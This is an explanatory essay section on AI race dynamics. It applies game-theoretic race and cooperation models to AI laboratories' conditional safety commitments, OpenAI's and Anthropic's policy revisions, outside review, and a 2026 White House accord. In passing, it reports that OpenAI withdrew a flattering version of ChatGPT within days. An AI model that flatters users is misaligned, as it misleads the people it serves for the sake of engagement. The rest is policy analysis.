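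A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Since it wins with probability 1/*n*, this costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

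*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from being careless, but it gains just as much ground by cutting corners. Safety therefore falls.

If everyone knows every team's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can discourage overtaking by setting *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a leader ahead by 1 can choose total safety, but a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five.

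The table gives the risk of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because teams that have it know when they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak takes big risks to have any hope of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead. In the example, two teams without this information take full precautions, but only just. If *µ* were 1.8 and *e* were 1, the risk would be 10% instead of zero.

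Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The model does not imply that laboratories should keep their safety work secret, because the dangerous information in it is about capability. Information about precautions can't help anyone in the model because the race happens only once, but firms that compete every quarter can respond when they catch a rival cheating on safety. In practice, though, it is hard to publish information about precautions without revealing capability, because a report that explains why an AI system is safe usually has to describe what the system can do.

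### Five conditions for cooperation

Laboratories may be able to avoid a race to underinvest in safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when a company benefits from investing properly in safety on the understanding that others will too. Companies can cooperate in this way and still compete fiercely on everything else.

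The table gives invented payoffs for one laboratory.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory is careful | 10 | 2 |
| This laboratory rushes | 9 | 4 |

This is another assurance game, so the laboratory should be careful only if it is confident enough that its rival will be. With these payoffs, the probability *p* that it gives to a careful rival must be at least 67%. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

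- **High trust:** the laboratory is more confident that its rival will be careful (*p* rises).
- **Shared upside:** it gains more when both are careful (the 10 rises).
- **Low exposure:** it loses less by being careful alone (the 2 rises).
- **Low advantage:** it gains less by rushing alone (the 9 falls).
- **Shared downside:** it loses more when both rush (the 4 falls).

Shifting any of the four payoffs by one point in favor of not rushing lowers the confidence the laboratory needs from 67% to 50%. A close race raises the confidence needed because it makes rushing alone more valuable. If the payoff for rushing alone rose from 9 to 11, no level of confidence would be enough.

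*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, even though the last condition suggests that fear of a catastrophe should help. In the example, this can happen if a rival that rushes can cause a disaster by itself. The disaster then hurts the careful laboratory as much as a careless one, so the 2 falls along with the 4, and the laboratory still needs 67% confidence. Fear of disaster makes a laboratory more careful only if its own care makes the disaster less likely.

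*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is worthwhile to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the 9 in the table is too high, and laboratories could escape the dilemma partly by correcting the mistaken belief that racing is worthwhile.

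Askell and colleagues also compare two attempts by industries to regulate themselves. American nuclear operators' inspection program has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear program and impose real penalties.

### How far the comparison with engagement holds

Firms are tempted to cut corners on both engagement and dangerous models, but a mistake with a dangerous model is much harder to undo. OpenAI withdrew HH, its flattering version of ChatGPT, within days. A laboratory can also withdraw a dangerous model from its own service, but it can't recover a stolen copy or weapon instructions that someone has already used. A threat to respond next quarter offers little protection if the first violation could be catastrophic. Askell and colleagues add that if AI progress is fast enough, development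 may become more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

Addictive design mainly hurts users, who can leave if they recognize the harm, but a dangerous model can hurt people who have never used it and so can't punish its maker by switching to a competitor. Lawsuits only partly solve this, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million.

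Cheating on a safety commitment can be as hard to spot as cheating on a promise not to train for engagement. Outsiders can see when a laboratory releases a model, but they can't easily see how well the laboratory tested it or what staff do with unreleased models. Even the laboratory may be unsure whether its commitment applies yet. Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds in its safety policy, but that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

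A lead is probably worth more in AI development than in the market for attention. In the two-firm engagement example, the restrained firm keeps 38% of the user's evening, while the loser in the race model may get nothing. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming that coming first is always so valuable, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. But leads could matter more if AI speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic said that, based on what it expects from future models, it had met a threshold concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. At that pace, a laboratory loses as much progress in a three-month delay as it used to lose in a six-month one.

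Having more chatbot firms in the market could encourage restraint on engagement but discourage restraint on dangerous models. In the engagement example, a restrained firm loses 24% of its attention when it has one rival and 15% when it has two. In the race model, going from two teams to five usually makes all of them less careful.

Together, these differences make safety promises harder to sustain than promises about engagement, and make their failure more harmful to everyone else. Instagram measured small losses in Project Daisy, its test of hiding like counts, but we can infer almost nothing from them about what a laboratory would lose by delaying its best model for six months.

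### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards needed for models that have them. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

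These conditions rule out silently copying a careless rival, but OpenAI applies all of them itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders would learn about an adjustment when OpenAI announced it, but might not be able to tell whether it was justified.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of the decision to make some disinformation testing voluntary. The clause also contrasts with OpenAI's 2018 promise, which Askell and colleagues cite, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. In the race model, keeping that promise would lower the danger by reducing both enmity and the number of teams. The 2025 clause instead applies when a rival is careless, and it can only lower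 OpenAI's requirements.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did, but Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might if other developers failed to keep similar commitments.

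Anthropic revised its safety policy several times. In October 2024, it made the policy more flexible and admitted to some small failures to follow the original, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It also extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it decided that their security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk.

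The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It gave three reasons: test results were too unclear to make a strong public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help. For example, security researchers at RAND think stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

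Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, argues that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It had met its ASL-3 standard alone at a reasonable cost, so it was anticipating a problem with future safeguards, not reporting that competition had already made existing ones too expensive.

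Three promises in the new policy depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead |
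| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it hasn't promised to. In the race model, the leader takes the most risk when the race is close. A team with a large enough lead would choose total safety without a promise, so Anthropic's firmest promise covers the situation where it seems to be needed least in the model. The promise could still be useful, because a real company with a large lead may be tempted to extend that lead.

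If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain in a written report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must approve the report.

### Who checks Anthropic's work

Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases.

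One such review, by the outside evaluator METR, has already produced public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings.

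The review appeared in November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. Although that is fast for an audit, it is slow when competing laboratories may be only a few months apart. METR also can't force Anthropic to delay a model, only make it more embarrassing to release one without a delay.

Anthropic says Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy. Google DeepMind's version from early 2025 is also partly conditional, because the company warns that its use of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them. All three laboratories have therefore left themselves some room to respond to less careful competitors. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks of this kind, which makes it harder for a laboratory to have none, but each company still largely writes its own.

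### The White House accord

The closest the laboratories have come to a joint promise is an accord that six American companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the ones that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to in December:

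| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

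Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but judging the auditor's quality is much harder. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards due in January are internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards. The accord is similar in this way to the Inspired Internet Pledge, whose members each chose their own actions.

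Still, a shared timetable makes it easier for any one company to start, because none of the six falls behind if they all hire auditors in the same month. The government's involvement may also give the companies more confidence in each other than a private promise would. However, the accord does little about rivals outside the group, and the published deadlines don't require any company to delay a dangerous model.

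It is unclear whether the accord will become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this, but *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration has also not been fully open about a separate voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish its rules. Rivals can't have much confidence in a review if they don't know what it involves.

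The table compares the main promises.

| Promise | Kind | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Unilateral, but open to revision | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's current plans for itself | Unilateral | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| Anthropic's promises about competitors | Conditional | Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold |
| OpenAI's framework | Unilateral, with a conditional exit | OpenAI's leadership and board |
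| Google DeepMind's framework | Partly conditional | Mainly Google DeepMind |
| White House accord | Collective but voluntary | Auditors that the companies hire |

### Do conditional promises sustain restraint or excuse its decline?

The argument for a conditional promise is that a company can realistically keep it. Such a promise can also discourage rivals from cheating, because they gain less if the careful laboratory won't let them pull far ahead. In the earlier example, suppose the right to respond raises a laboratory's payoff from being careful alone from 2 to 3, and lowers the payoff from rushing alone from 9 to 8. Each laboratory then needs to be only 33% sure that the other will be careful, instead of 67%.

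GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends the 2026 policy on similar grounds, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A promise that rivals expect a company to drop under pressure gives them no reason to be careful, and may mislead the public.

But GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its promises, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In the example, the conditional promise would keep both laboratories careful if each had 70% confidence in the other, but both would rush if such doubts lowered that confidence to 30%.

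This problem grows with the number of competitors. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. With two rivals, there is a 19% chance that at least one will give OpenAI grounds to reconsider its requirements. With five, the chance is 41%. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the same weakness. It applies only if all of them are careful, so one reckless company can release every other company from its promise.

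The effect of a conditional promise therefore depends on its direction. OpenAI's clause lets it do less if a rival does less, whereas Anthropic's promises about competitors commit it to do more if they do more, which could gradually raise standards. But Anthropic also gave itself more freedom to do less when it dropped its older unconditional promise. It made that change before any rival had forced it to, so it wasn't simply responding to a competitor's cheating, as a firm does in the repeated game.

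A conditional promise would be harder to abuse if someone other than the company decided when the condition had been met, and if the company said in advance how far its standards could fall and when it would restore them. The auditors hired under the accord could decide whether the condition had been met, although the published deadlines don't require it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also plans to go beyond promises about individual models and propose policies on the speed of AI research itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation as well. A law could cover a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic's own promises leave out, because it would bind the rival too.
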